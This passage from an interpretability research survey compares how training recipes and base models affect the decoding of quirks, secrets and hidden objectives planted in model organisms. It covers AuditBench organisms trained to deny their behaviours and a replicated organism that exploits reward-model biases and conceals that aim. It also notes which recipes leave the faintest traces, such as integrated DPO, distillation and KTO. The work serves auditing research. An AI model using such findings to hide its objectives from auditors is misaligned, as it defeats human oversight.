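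| Recipe | Baking facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Mixed DPO | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Unmixed DPO | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Mixed transcript distillation | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Unmixed transcript distillation | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Mixed synthetic documents | 2.1% | 0.12% | excluded |
| Unmixed synthetic documents | 2.4% | 0.04% | excluded |
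| Highest divided by lowest | about 200 | about 60 | about 20 |

Unmixed synthetic documents give the highest score for baking and the lowest for Italian food. Unmixed transcript distillation gives the highest score for submarines but the second lowest for Italian food. So someone who tested recipes on one quirk and picked the hardest to decode could end up with the easiest one for another quirk.

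The ratios in the last row need some caution because many of the scores they compare may be noise. Six of the seven Italian-food scores, including integrated DPO's top score, come from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues report that the logit lens doesn't rise above its noise floor for this quirk. At the second-to-last layer, mixed DPO leads with 1.9% and integrated DPO has only 0.3%, though the three DPO recipes still score higher than the other four. The submarine scores are the most trustworthy, and their spread is twentyfold.

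These recipes also differ in more than their objective. Transcript distillation and synthetic document fine-tuning both use ordinary supervised training, so a gap between them comes from the text, not the objective. Comparing transcript distillation with post-hoc DPO (DPO applied to a finished chat model) better isolates the objective, because the transcripts are the preferred answers from the DPO pairs, but the amount of training still differs. For submarines, the unmixed DPO organism was trained on 368 examples and the unmixed transcript organism on 1,040, at the same learning rate.

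There is a good reason to expect the two objectives to leave different traces in a model. Transcript distillation raises the probability of every token in the preferred answer. DPO moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and ∇ is the change in the weights that raises it fastest. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Suppose that the preferred answer begins "Bake the cake at 450°F" and the rejected one begins "Bake the cake at 350°F". The tokens before the number have the same context in both answers, so their contributions cancel exactly. The tokens after it have slightly different contexts, so theirs cancel only in part. DPO therefore puts most of its pressure on the false temperature, while transcript distillation also pushes the model towards talking about cakes in general.

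This could make a DPO organism harder to decode, because training has shifted it less towards the subject as a whole, or easier, because a larger share of the remaining shift concerns the quirk itself. The logit lens scores for submarines fit the first possibility, with the unmixed DPO organism at 20.8% and its transcript counterpart at 68.7%. The scores for Italian food fit the second, though they may be noise.

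The quirks also differ in their data. Szablewski and colleagues had a language model write the baking pairs from scratch, but made the submarine pairs by rewriting answers from existing data sets. When the recipes rank differently for baking and submarines, the cause could be the quirk or how the data was made.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Diluting an organism's training data can make it harder to decode. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) provides the main evidence for this. The study covered 33 organisms built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were trained on harmful advice, one had learned to love cats from lists of numbers, and six were Taboo organisms, which keep a secret.

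Researchers ran each organism and its base model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the organism's training, the differences revealed what the training was about. For an organism with false beliefs about baking, the most probable tokens decoded from the difference included "Culinary". When the researchers steered the organism with the same difference and asked for a joke about a barista, it wrote about a cake baking method. An investigator model that received such results identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

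Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a constant shift of the activations towards cakes helps on all of them, so training does nothing to limit the shift to conversations about cakes. When the researchers removed the shift, the organisms did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, as expected from overfitting.

A simple model shows what unrelated data should do. Let b be the strength of the constant shift, and suppose that the ideal strength is 1 on quirk examples and 0 on unrelated ones. If a share m of the examples is unrelated, the average loss is

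(1 − m)(b − 1)² + m b²

and it is lowest at b = 1 − m. With one unrelated example for every ten quirk examples, b is 0.91. With equal amounts, it is 0.5. The shift shrinks in proportion to the dilution, and a real model could shrink it further by learning to recognise when the subject is cakes.

However, a smaller shift doesn't necessarily lower an oracle's score. The oracle receives only the direction of the difference, which depends on how large the shift is relative to everything else that training changed. If mixing halves both the shift towards cakes and the other changes, the oracle receives the same input as before.

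Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training set removed most of the readable trace, but in some cases the organisms also learned their planted facts less well, so part of the fall in readability could come from a weaker behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues guarded against this by tuning the mixed and unmixed organisms to similar quirk expression rates. They also used far more unrelated data, which made up half of their mixture. They report that the earlier study found a reliable fall in readability with as little as one unrelated example for every ten quirk examples.

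Mixing no longer reliably lowered accuracy. Of the eight pairs of OLMo organisms compared using the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. These are single runs, so eight pairs could easily miss a modest average effect, but they are enough to rule out that a half-and-half mixture always makes a quirk harder to decode.

The logit lens results agree somewhat better with the earlier finding. For submarines, mixing cut the score from 20.8% to 9.5% with DPO and from 68.7% to 16.2% with transcript distillation. Many of the other logit lens scores are below the noise floor, and steering gives too little signal to draw a conclusion.

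One possible reason for the disagreement is that the researchers sometimes trained a diluted organism on many more quirk examples to bring it back to the target rate, which may have restored some of the trace that dilution removed. The mixed DPO organism for baking was trained on about 6,750 quirk examples, against 2,688 for the unmixed one. For submarines with DPO, the two numbers were close (about 320 and 368), so extra training can't explain every pair.

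The unrelated data may matter too. For DPO and transcript distillation, it came from HelpSteer3, a collection of rated answers. The researchers later found that about 36% of its entries were duplicates, so the mixed organisms were probably trained on many unrelated examples more than once, which makes the mixture less varied than its size suggests.

### Where the training text comes from

Two organisms can have the same quirk, objective and mixture but be trained on different text. To test the effect of changing the text, Szablewski and colleagues made a second data set for the submarine quirk and used it to train organisms with five recipes: integrated DPO, and mixed and unmixed versions of post-hoc DPO and transcript distillation.

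The original set took its military questions from existing collections of preference pairs. A Gemini model rewrote each preferred answer to mention submarines, and the original answer became the rejected one. For the second set, Gemini wrote the question, a preferred answer that mentioned submarines, and a rejected answer that differed only in not mentioning them.

The organisms trained on the fully synthetic text were generally harder to decode, but the paper is inconsistent about how widely this holds. According to the main text, there was a drop for every recipe and every decoder. According to the chart's caption, the synthetic organisms were generally less readable with the logit lens and steering, but the caption does not mention the oracle. In both, the size of the drop varied widely, and according to the appendix, the order of the recipes also changed. The case for a drop in oracle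 accuracy is therefore weaker than the main text suggests.

The quirk rates are also less well matched than elsewhere in the study. With mixed transcript distillation, the organism mentioned submarines in 76.6% of its answers after training on the original text and 67.8% after training on the synthetic text, a gap of about three standard errors. With integrated DPO, the rates were 80.5% and 73.6%. The weaker quirk may explain some of the drop in these two cases. It can't explain the drop with post-hoc DPO, where the synthetic organisms mentioned submarines more often than the originals (80.5% against 77.5% with mixing, and 80.7% against 74.9% without).

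The training settings also changed. Transcript distillation used a learning rate 2.5 times as high on the synthetic text, and mixed DPO used about four times as many examples. The researchers have not identified which features of the text are responsible.

The way each preference pair was built may explain the drop for the DPO organisms. In the original set, Gemini rewrote only the preferred answer, so the two answers differ in writer as well as in submarine content. DPO would then push the organism towards Gemini's wording as well as towards submarines. In the synthetic set, Gemini wrote both answers, so most of the push towards its wording cancels out. This wouldn't directly explain a drop with transcript distillation, which uses no rejected answers.

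### Planting a quirk during ordinary post-training

Integrated DPO plants the quirk during the model's ordinary post-training instead of in a separate round afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues went back to the version of OLMo from before its DPO stage, and prepared the data differently for each quirk:

- For baking, they added synthetic pairs, each with one false fact, which made up about 2.4% of the data.
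- For Italian food, they rewrote the preferred answers to existing questions about food, in about 1.2% of the pairs.
- For submarines, they added rewritten pairs from other data sets, which made up about 1.8%.

They then ran the whole stage, so the model learned its ordinary behaviour and its quirk together. For every pair with the quirk, there were roughly 40 to 80 without it.

The average oracle accuracy of 10.8% suggests that the usual organisms are easier to decode than models that acquire a behaviour this way. The choice of reference model doesn't explain the gap, because on OLMo the differences for the post-hoc organisms also include a full round of ordinary DPO.

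It is less clear which part of the procedure matters. Compared with most post-hoc DPO runs on OLMo, integrated DPO uses far more unrelated data, a lower learning rate and larger batches, and it happens earlier in training. An evaluator could separate the effect of the training stage from the other differences by training the finished OLMo model on the same altered data with the same settings. If that organism were as hard to decode as the integrated one, the unrelated data or the settings would be responsible. If it were much easier, the stage would matter. The half-and-half mixtures can't answer this question because the integrated data contains a much larger share of unrelated examples.

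The name "integrated" also fits the Gemma organisms less well than those built on the other base model. Google has not published Gemma's post-training data, so the researchers took the finished chat model, trained it further with DPO on OLMo's data, and added the quirk during that training. The Gemma organisms therefore acquired their quirks alongside a large amount of ordinary training, but not during Gemma's own post-training.

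Szablewski and colleagues expect that quirks planted even earlier would be still harder to detect, because more of the later training would be entangled with them. Nobody has tested this with their organisms. They changed only the DPO stage, not the pretraining and supervised fine-tuning before it or the reinforcement learning after it.

### Learning the quirk from another model's answers

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers, also produced organisms that are hard to decode, and it took fewer resources. Szablewski and colleagues gave each student a different base model from its teacher to avoid subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. The students' quirk rates roughly matched their teachers'. The table compares average oracle accuracy for the distilled and directly trained organisms, all of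 which have quirks rather than secrets.

| Organisms | Number | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Directly trained, all recipes | 38 | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, integrated DPO only | 6 | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 75 | 16.3% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 12 | 4.8% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 24 | 6.0% |
| Students of transcript teachers | 24 | 28.9% |
| Students of synthetic-document teachers | 15 | 21.7% |

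The students averaged 5.3 to 55.0 points lower than the directly trained organisms, depending on the quirk and base model, and they were lower for every quirk on both base models. This is the most consistent effect of a recipe in the study, and it is based on far more organisms than the comparison between objectives.

The teacher's recipe still made a large difference. An oracle was nearly five times as successful on students of transcript teachers as on students of post-hoc DPO teachers, although both learned by the same method. Students of post-hoc DPO teachers also scored lower than the integrated organisms (6.0% against 10.8%), and they can be made without access to a full post-training pipeline. The gap between 6.0% and 4.8% is too small to matter, and both averages are close to the oracle's noise floor at the earlier layer.

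The effect of mixing was as unpredictable for students as for the directly trained organisms. Adding the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts lowered oracle accuracy by 17.4 points on average for students of transcript teachers, but raised it by 9.8 points for students of synthetic-document teachers. It made almost no difference for students of DPO teachers, whose scores had little room to fall.

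### Does unnatural training text leave the trace?

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual organisms are easy to decode partly because their training text is unnatural. The base model would rarely write a baking guide that requires a 450°F oven, or an answer about army logistics with an irrelevant passage on submarines. Learning to produce such text could require broad changes to the model, and a decoder may pick up those changes even on unrelated prompts. A student instead learns from the teacher's normal answers, in which the quirk appears in otherwise ordinary text.

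The results by teacher fit this idea. A teacher trained on transcripts learns to imitate every word of the unnatural answers, so it may pass some of their style to its students. A teacher trained with DPO learns mainly from the contrast between two answers, so its writing may change less, and its students would then learn the quirk with little unusual style.

However, distillation also dilutes the quirk, because the researchers did not filter the teachers' answers. A baking teacher shows its quirk in about 30% of its answers to relevant prompts, and an Italian-food teacher in about one in eight. In ordinary transcript distillation without mixing, every answer shows the quirk. The students might therefore be hard to decode because most of their training text did not contain the quirk, regardless of its style.

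The oracle did particularly well on students of prompted teachers compared with the other students. This is evidence against the proposed cause. If it were right, these students should be among the hardest to decode, because their teachers only follow an instruction and never trained on the unnatural text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of these students also showed the quirk on unrelated prompts, and a blind investigator could identify some of them without a decoder. But the result does mean that learning from a model's own answers isn't enough to make a quirk hard to read.

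The explanation also differs from that of Minder and colleagues, who blame a subject that all the examples share, not the way the examples are written. Two changes to the transcripts would help to separate the explanations, provided that the quirk rates still match:

| Change to the transcripts | If the wording leaves the trace | If the shared subject leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| The base model rewrites every answer in its own words but keeps the quirk | Accuracy falls | Little change |
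| The same writer adds equally unnatural answers on many other subjects | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Both effects could be real, in which case each change would lower accuracy somewhat. The existing mixing experiments don't provide the second test, because HelpSteer3 differs from the quirk data in both subject and wording.

To test for dilution, an evaluator could train two students on the same teacher's answers, one on all of them and the other only on those that show the quirk. The evaluator should train each student until both show the quirk at the same rate. If the second student were then much easier to decode, the quirk-free answers would be making the first harder to decode.

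Another control would train an organism on the rejected answers from the baking pairs, which match the preferred answers in subject and style but contain the correct facts. This organism would have no quirk. If the investigator still guessed that the training was about baking, and the coarse judge accepted the guess, then part of the real organisms' score would come from the subject of their training rather than from their false beliefs.

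### How recipes differ in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares recipes in much larger organisms. Its 56 organisms, all built on Llama 3.3 70B, cover fourteen behaviours, each planted with four recipes. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. Like the Taboo organisms, these are trained to conceal something, but they conceal a behaviour rather than a piece of information, so they are not secret-keeping organisms in the same sense.

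The recipes combine two ways to teach the organism the behaviour with two ways to stop it from admitting to the behaviour. Half of the organisms learned from 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model with the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues then collected conversations in which a model had confessed, and used another model to rewrite the confessions as denials. Supervised fine-tuning trained the organism to imitate the denials. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, also trained it to avoid the original confessions. Both methods included 1,000 conversations that show the behaviour, so even the synthetic-document organisms were trained on some direct demonstrations.

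In each run, an investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to an organism and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs per organism with each of 13 sets of tools, five of which used the organism's activations. Its success rate depends on the agent, the tools and the organism, so it is not a decoding accuracy.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on organisms that combined synthetic documents with supervised denials, the easiest recipe, and in 22.2% on those that combined transcripts with KTO, the hardest. The recipe also determined whether activation-based tools were more useful than chat alone. The table compares the average success rate for the five activation-based tools with the agent's success rate when it could only chat.

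| Recipe | Effect of activation-based tools |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents, supervised denials | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts, supervised denials | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Synthetic documents, KTO | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts, KTO | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Activation oracles were one of the two best activation-based tools, and beat chat alone on eight of the fourteen behaviours. On one synthetic-document organism with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle and in only one without it. An evaluator who had tested the tools only on organisms like this one would have greatly overestimated their value for the KTO organisms. (The oracle read the organisms' own activations, without a reference model.)

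There is strong evidence that the recipe matters for the whole audit, since each recipe covers the same fourteen behaviours, but much weaker evidence that it changes how readable the activations are. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did, but they did not adjust the training to make the behaviour equally strong across recipes. The synthetic-document organisms also confessed more readily, even after being trained not to, and an agent that gets a confession in conversation can identify the behaviour without a decoder.

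The study's best tools didn't use activations, which supports this reading. In one of them, a helper model writes many opening phrases and the organism continues each as plain text, outside the usual chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest recipe. Organisms trained on documents apparently tend to continue a document the way they learned, so their behaviour is easier to find by any method.

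The tuning of the tools may also favour some recipes. The researchers chose the steering strengths and the filters for the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens based on what worked on twelve organisms, all with supervised denials. Some of the disadvantage on KTO organisms could come from settings that suited the other recipe. Tuning the tools separately on a few KTO organisms would show how much.

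A recipe can also contain mistakes. In the first version of the KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The organisms learned to finish their answers and then invent the user's reply. In the worst affected organism, this happened in 66.3% of responses to a small set of test prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the organisms, which lowered the rate to 0.6%, and then repeated their experiments. The success rates above come from the corrected organisms, so they are not comparable with those in earlier versions of the paper.

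### Secret-keeping organisms with different mixtures

There is little evidence on how the training recipe affects the decoding of secrets. Cywiński and colleagues added ordinary chat to the training data for their later Taboo organisms but also changed other training settings, so comparing the two generations doesn't isolate the effect of the chat.

The 20 Taboo organisms built for *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* are better suited to this purpose. Ten were trained only on the game and ten on an equal mixture of the game and other data. A researcher could therefore compare the two recipes in ten pairs, each with the same word and style of refusal, although each organism was trained only once.

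Mixing may matter more for Taboo than for quirks because all the hints in one organism's training data point to a single word, which makes the examples even more alike in subject than a set of conversations about food. By Minder and colleagues' account, that should leave a strong constant trace, and they found one in Taboo organisms, among others. But the published Taboo recipe already has ten times as much unrelated chat, relative to its quirk-like data, as the mixed recipes of Szablewski and colleagues. It may therefore have already removed most of any trace that chat can remove from the organisms behind the oracle's 21%.

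A researcher could test this directly by training organisms on the same word with no chat, with equal amounts of chat and game, and with the published ratio of ten to one. They could save one version of each organism after a fixed number of hint conversations, and another once its hints identify the word as often as the other organisms' hints do. If the diluted organisms were harder to decode only in the first version, the chat would mainly have slowed learning of the word. If they were harder to decode in both, dilution would make the secret less readable, and scores from organisms trained with little chat would overstate how well a decoder works on those trained with more.

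## Changing the base model

Moving a secret to a new base model usually changes the organism, the oracle that decodes it and the layers the oracle reads at the same time, so a lower score on the new model could come from any of these changes. Most of the evidence comes from organisms with quirks, invented facts, harmful advice or a hidden objective, and little of it concerns secrets.

Models differ in depth, so the layers that oracles run on change with the base model. Szablewski and colleagues ran their oracles on the 8th and 15th of OLMo's 16 layers and the 13th and 25th of Gemma's 26, which are halfway and about 95% of the way up in both models. Matching relative depth is sensible, but layers at the same relative depth may not have the same function. Even within OLMo, steering worked much better at the middle layer for the Italian-food quirk and at the later layers for the submarine quirk,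 so the best depth on one base model may not be the best on another.

Smaller details also change with the base model. Gemma 3 has no separate place for a system prompt, so instructions had to go in the user's message. A secret word may be one token in one model and two in another, which matters for the logit lens because it ranks single tokens.

### Separating the organism from the oracle

A crossed design tests oracles built from each base model on organisms built from every base model. The invented scores below are for organisms built from base models A and B and trained on the same words.

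| | Oracle built from A | Oracle built from B |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms built on A | 40% | 30% |
| Organisms built on B | 22% | 20% |

An ordinary evaluation includes only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where accuracy falls from 40% to 20%. With the other two cells, we can divide this 20-point drop between the organisms and the oracles. Averaged over the two oracles, accuracy is 35% for organisms on A and 21% for organisms on B, a difference of 14 points. Averaged over the organisms, accuracy is 31% for the oracle built from A and 25% for the oracle built from B, a difference of 6 points. The two differences always add up to the total drop, so here the organisms account for 14 of the 20 points and the oracles for 6.

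In the table, the two cells where oracles read their own base model average 30%, and the other two average 26%. Some own-model advantage seems likely in practice. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Costarelli, Allen and Field and by Belinda Li and colleagues in which one model learned to explain another's internal states. Li and colleagues found that models explained their own computations better than a different model did.

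The main practical obstacle is that activations from different base models have different lengths. One solution is to train, along with the oracle, a matrix M that converts each foreign activation v into a vector Mv of the right length. Each of the four cells then needs its own trained oracle, preferably with several seeds. Training an oracle took about 10 hours on one H100 for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma 2 9B. If training an oracle to read a foreign model takes about as long, four oracles would take about 44 hours, and three seeds of each would take about 132.

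A control that takes less work is to put the secret word in the prompt of each unmodified base model and ask the oracle for it. If oracle A succeeds 90% of the time and oracle B 45%, a similar gap on the organisms probably has little to do with how training stored the secret. The evaluator can also test several layers on practice organisms for each base model and choose the best one before the real test.

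*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tests different oracles on different organisms, but only with Qwen3-8B as the base model. It compares "base", "own" and "cross" oracles on its Taboo organisms. The base oracles recovered the hidden words, while fine-tuned oracles could develop blind spots for particular concepts, even though the base model was unchanged.

### Facts about invented people

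The widest comparison of base models uses the organisms that learned facts about invented people without learning to hide those facts. Karvonen and colleagues gave each of the 100 people a country of origin and five favourites, then shuffled these attributes between people so that a name gave no clue to them. Ahmed Hassan, for example, could come from Italy and like jollof rice. A Claude model then wrote 500 short biographies and interviews about each person for the training data.

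In the test, the organism receives only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle answers a question about one attribute. The oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B reached about 14%, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many answers were correct for only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one such answer would score 3% to 5%, close to the 5% that the open-weight models scored without oracle training.

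The gap between 14% and 35% doesn't show that facts are easier to read in Haiku, because its oracle differs in many ways.

| | Open-weight oracles | Haiku oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Where activations enter | After the second layer | At the first layer |
| How they enter | Added to the oracle's own activation | Replace it |
| Weights trained | An adapter | The whole model |
| Depths used in training | 25%, 50% and 75% | One middle layer |
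| Text-prediction task | Earlier and later text | Earlier text only |
| Tokens in a multi-token test | The full prompt | The last three |

The choice of learning rate could improve the Haiku oracle's answers to open questions while worsening its yes-or-no answers, or the reverse. The rate chosen was also not the best for classifying text, where the oracle's scores were somewhat low. Since the invented-people test uses open questions, this rate may have raised the oracle's score on that test while lowering its accuracy elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues say that other learning rates would have changed some numbers but not the basic results.

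The paper's second possible explanation is that Haiku stored the facts differently. Only a crossed design would test this properly, but a simpler experiment, training an oracle for Qwen3-8B with the Haiku procedure, would help. If its score rose from 14% to around 30%, the procedure would explain most of the gap.

The highest achievable score is also unclear. In the original version of this test, by Millicent Li and colleagues, linear probes reached only 25%, though with different data. An oracle that scores 14% may therefore be closer to the maximum than it appears.

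### Narrow oracle training on Gemma and Qwen

In the Taboo test of secrets, an oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions matched or nearly matched the best earlier interpretability methods on the Gemma organisms. On Qwen3-8B, the same narrow training gave poor results on Taboo and on the invented people. Adding the yes-or-no questions and especially the text-prediction task produced large gains. An evaluator could therefore consider the extra training data essential after testing only Qwen, but a modest improvement after testing only Gemma.

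On Gemma, the decoder matches the earlier methods on Taboo with the full prompt, but this is a limited success because they score only about 4%.

The narrow oracle may also have failed on Qwen because its learning rate wasn't tuned for that model. Karvonen and colleagues compared learning rates only on Gemma, then used the same rate, 0.00001, for every open-weight oracle. Since the narrow oracle is so sensitive to this setting, it might do much better on Qwen with a rate chosen for that model. Results for the more stable full-mixture oracle are easier to compare across base models.

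A similar problem affects the choice of layer where activations enter the oracle. Moving it from the first layer to the second lowered the training loss by about 10% on Llama but made no significant difference on Qwen or Gemma. The researchers ran the decoding tests for this change only on Llama, so they chose one setting on Gemma and the other on Llama. Tuning on one base model and applying the result to all is reasonable when training is expensive, but it may give that model an advantage when the base models are compared.

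### When the same data plants different behaviour

The six organisms trained on risky advice show that what a model learns from this training can depend on the base model. Half of their training data was ordinary chat. After training, Karvonen and colleagues asked each organism ten standard questions on unrelated subjects to test whether the bad advice had made it harmful more generally.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
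|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 18% ± 8% misaligned answers | Negligible |
| Bad medical advice | Negligible | Negligible |
| Extreme-sports advice | Negligible | Negligible |

Neither the base model nor the financial data alone explains this pattern, because Qwen3-8B stayed well behaved after the medical and sports data, and Gemma received the same financial data. Financial advice could have a special effect on Qwen3-8B, but with one run in each cell, such an effect would look the same as one unusual training run. The rate also comes from only ten questions, so one or two of them could account for much of it. Several more training runs of both financial organisms would take little compute and would help distinguish a special effect from an unusual run.

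The difference can affect decoding scores. In this test, the oracle described how the organism's activations differed from the base model's at the first ten tokens of a request for a joke. A GPT-5-based agent received ten of these descriptions and could question both models before guessing what the training had changed. A score above 2 out of 5 required noticing that something was wrong with the model. A better decoder could therefore score 4 on the Qwen financial organism and 2 on its Gemma counterpart even if it interpreted both organisms' activations correctly.

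### How much training each base model needs

Matching the planted behaviour across base models can require very different amounts of training. The table shows how many examples Szablewski and colleagues used to reach their target quirk rates. The two organisms in each row were trained with the same learning rate and batch size.

| Quirk and recipe | OLMo | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Baking, mixed DPO | 13,504 | 12,288 |
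| Baking, unmixed DPO | 2,688 | 384 |
| Italian food, mixed transcript distillation | 3,904 | 560 |
| Italian food, mixed synthetic documents | 1,152 | 112 |
| Submarines, unmixed transcript distillation | 1,040 | 240 |

Gemma needed about a tenth as many training examples as OLMo to reach the same quirk rate in one case, and nearly as many in another. An evaluator who changes the base model therefore usually can't hold both the amount of training and the quirk rate constant. Keeping the training the same shows what happens when someone applies a published recipe without adjusting it, but matching the quirk rate is better for comparing how readable a behaviour is across base models.

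Base models also differ in how they respond to instructions. A few short sentences of instruction were enough to make OLMo bring up submarines without any training. Gemma received a long set of rules and still mentioned submarines in only 62.5% of its answers to military questions, 15 points below the Gemma organism it was meant to match.

### Quirk rankings on OLMo and Gemma

Szablewski and colleagues compared their two base models using the oracle and steering. The models have similar numbers of parameters, so the comparison is mainly between model families. The organisms have quirks rather than secrets.

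| Quirk | Do the recipes rank the same on both base models? | Recipes compared |
|---|---|---|
| Italian food | Largely, with both decoders | 7 |
| Submarines | A mixed picture | 5 |
| Baking facts | No, with substantial differences | 7 |

The agreement on Italian food is more convincing than it first appears. The quirk rates of the seven organisms on each base model are not perfectly equal, so a shared ranking might just mean that the same recipes taught the quirk more strongly on both. The rates suggest otherwise. Unmixed DPO produced the highest rate on OLMo, at 14.5%, and the lowest on Gemma, at 9.2%. The rank correlation is a convenient summary. With no ties, it is

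ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of recipes and d is the difference between a recipe's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the Italian-food quirk rates, it is about −0.3, so differences in how often the organisms showed the quirk probably don't explain why their decoding scores rank similarly.

The mixed result for submarines is weak evidence in either direction. With seven recipes, ρ must be at least about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and with five, the rankings must match perfectly. Two noisy measurements of the same true ranking would often fail to reach significance.

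The disagreement on baking is harder to interpret. Decoders generally did poorly on this quirk, and small errors can easily reorder low scores. But retraining the OLMo baking organisms with new data orders changed their scores very little, so chance is a less likely explanation for the OLMo results. There were no such reruns on Gemma, so one or two unusual Gemma runs could have caused the disagreement.

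One result did carry over. Integrated DPO had roughly the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk on both base models. If all recipes were equally readable, the chance of a particular recipe coming in the bottom two for all three quirks on one base model would be

2/7 × 2/7 × 2/5 ≈ 3.3%

and the chance of it happening on both would be about 0.1%. Five recipes appear in all three comparisons, so the chance that at least one of them would do this is no more than about 0.5%. Ties between very low scores make the figure approximate, but the second base model turns a suggestive pattern into fairly strong evidence.

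The Gemma organisms are an imperfect replication because they all went through DPO on OLMo's preference data, while the reference is the Gemma chat model from before that step. The difference the oracle reads on Gemma therefore includes a second round of chat training designed for another model, whereas on OLMo it includes only part of the model's normal training.

Decoders were also less accurate on distilled students for both base models, but no student shared its teacher's base model, so part of the drop could come from moving the quirk between model families. Distilling into students that share their teacher's base model would test this, though it risks subliminal learning.

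This comparison covers only the oracle and steering, so it cannot show whether logit lens results differ as much between base models as they do between recipes. The researchers tested sparse autoencoders only on Gemma, because the method needs a dictionary trained for the particular base model and few models have a suitable one.

### A hidden objective on a new base model

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained an organism to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this aim. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the organism on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Because the organism conceals an objective, it is closer to AuditBench's organisms than to Taboo.

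The replication first trained Llama on the original synthetic documents, which describe 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. Next, DPO rewarded answers that exploited the biases. A final round of DPO trained the organism not to reveal its objective, using conversations in which Claude had tried to make it do so.

The main behaviour did replicate. The organism also exploited five biases that the researchers had left out of the DPO data, and its confessions fell to nearly zero after the final round. Two simple ways of extracting the objective gave different results from the original:

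| Method | Original organism | Llama organism |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the organism write the user's next message | 1.2% of samples revealed something | Near zero |
| Letting it complete a third-person description of the assistant | 11.4% | Near zero |

Sheshadri and colleagues drew 100 samples with each method on Llama. If the first method's true success rate were still 1.2%, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing no successes, so its rate could be the same on both models. If the second method's true rate were still 11.4%, that chance would be about one in 180,000, so its rate almost certainly differs between the models.

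The difference may not come from the base model. The original recipe used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the replication used DPO, and the training against confessions also differed. The switch to DPO also affected the behaviour, because a version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone generalised less well to the biases left out of training. Training a second base model with exactly the replication's procedure would show how much the results depend on Llama.

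Sheshadri and colleagues looked at the 20 most active features of a standard sparse autoencoder for Llama, and found one that fired both where the organism exploited a bias and on the training documents about biases. In the original Llama, this feature responded mostly to scientific and technical text, including some about AI. They already knew the objective when they chose the feature, and they did not test whether an auditor without that knowledge would have understood it. The result shows that the activations contain a relevant signal on the new base model, but it provides no decoding accuracy to compare with the earlier base model.

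### Model size

Comparisons between base models often vary both size and model family. Llama 3.3 70B is about eight times as large as Qwen3-8B or Gemma 2 9B, but it also differs from them in developer, training data and architecture. Haiku's size is not public. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B are so close in size that a large difference between their results probably has another cause.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the smaller oracles in batches of 16 examples and the larger Llama oracle in batches of 64, at the same learning rate. One pass through a million examples therefore takes about 62,500 updates for the smaller oracles and 15,600 for the Llama oracle. If the Llama oracle scored lower on a test, fewer updates could be the cause.

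No published study appears to have tested activation oracles on the same secret in several sizes of one model family. The closest study of model size, by van der Wal and colleagues, covers five sizes of one family but has no organisms with planted secrets. The organisms of Minder and colleagues also vary in size, and any that share a family, a recipe and a planted fact would be a useful starting point for comparing the results of steering and the logit lens across sizes.

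A good test would plant the same words in models of at least three sizes from one family, with several runs at each size, and match how clearly the hints identify the word. It would also tune the oracle's learning rate separately for each size. Even then, a larger organism would normally come with a larger oracle, which may be better at using whatever it receives. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* warns of this problem, since an oracle is itself a capable language model and may be able to answer a question without reading the target's deeper internal state.

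One way to measure that ability is to train a model on the same questions with the preceding text as input instead of the activations, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* tried. If this text-only model improved with size as much as the oracle did, the oracle's improvement would not be evidence that larger models are easier to read. For a secret that never appears in the text, the evaluator could instead give oracles of different sizes the activations of the same organism, using the matrix M to adjust the activations' length.

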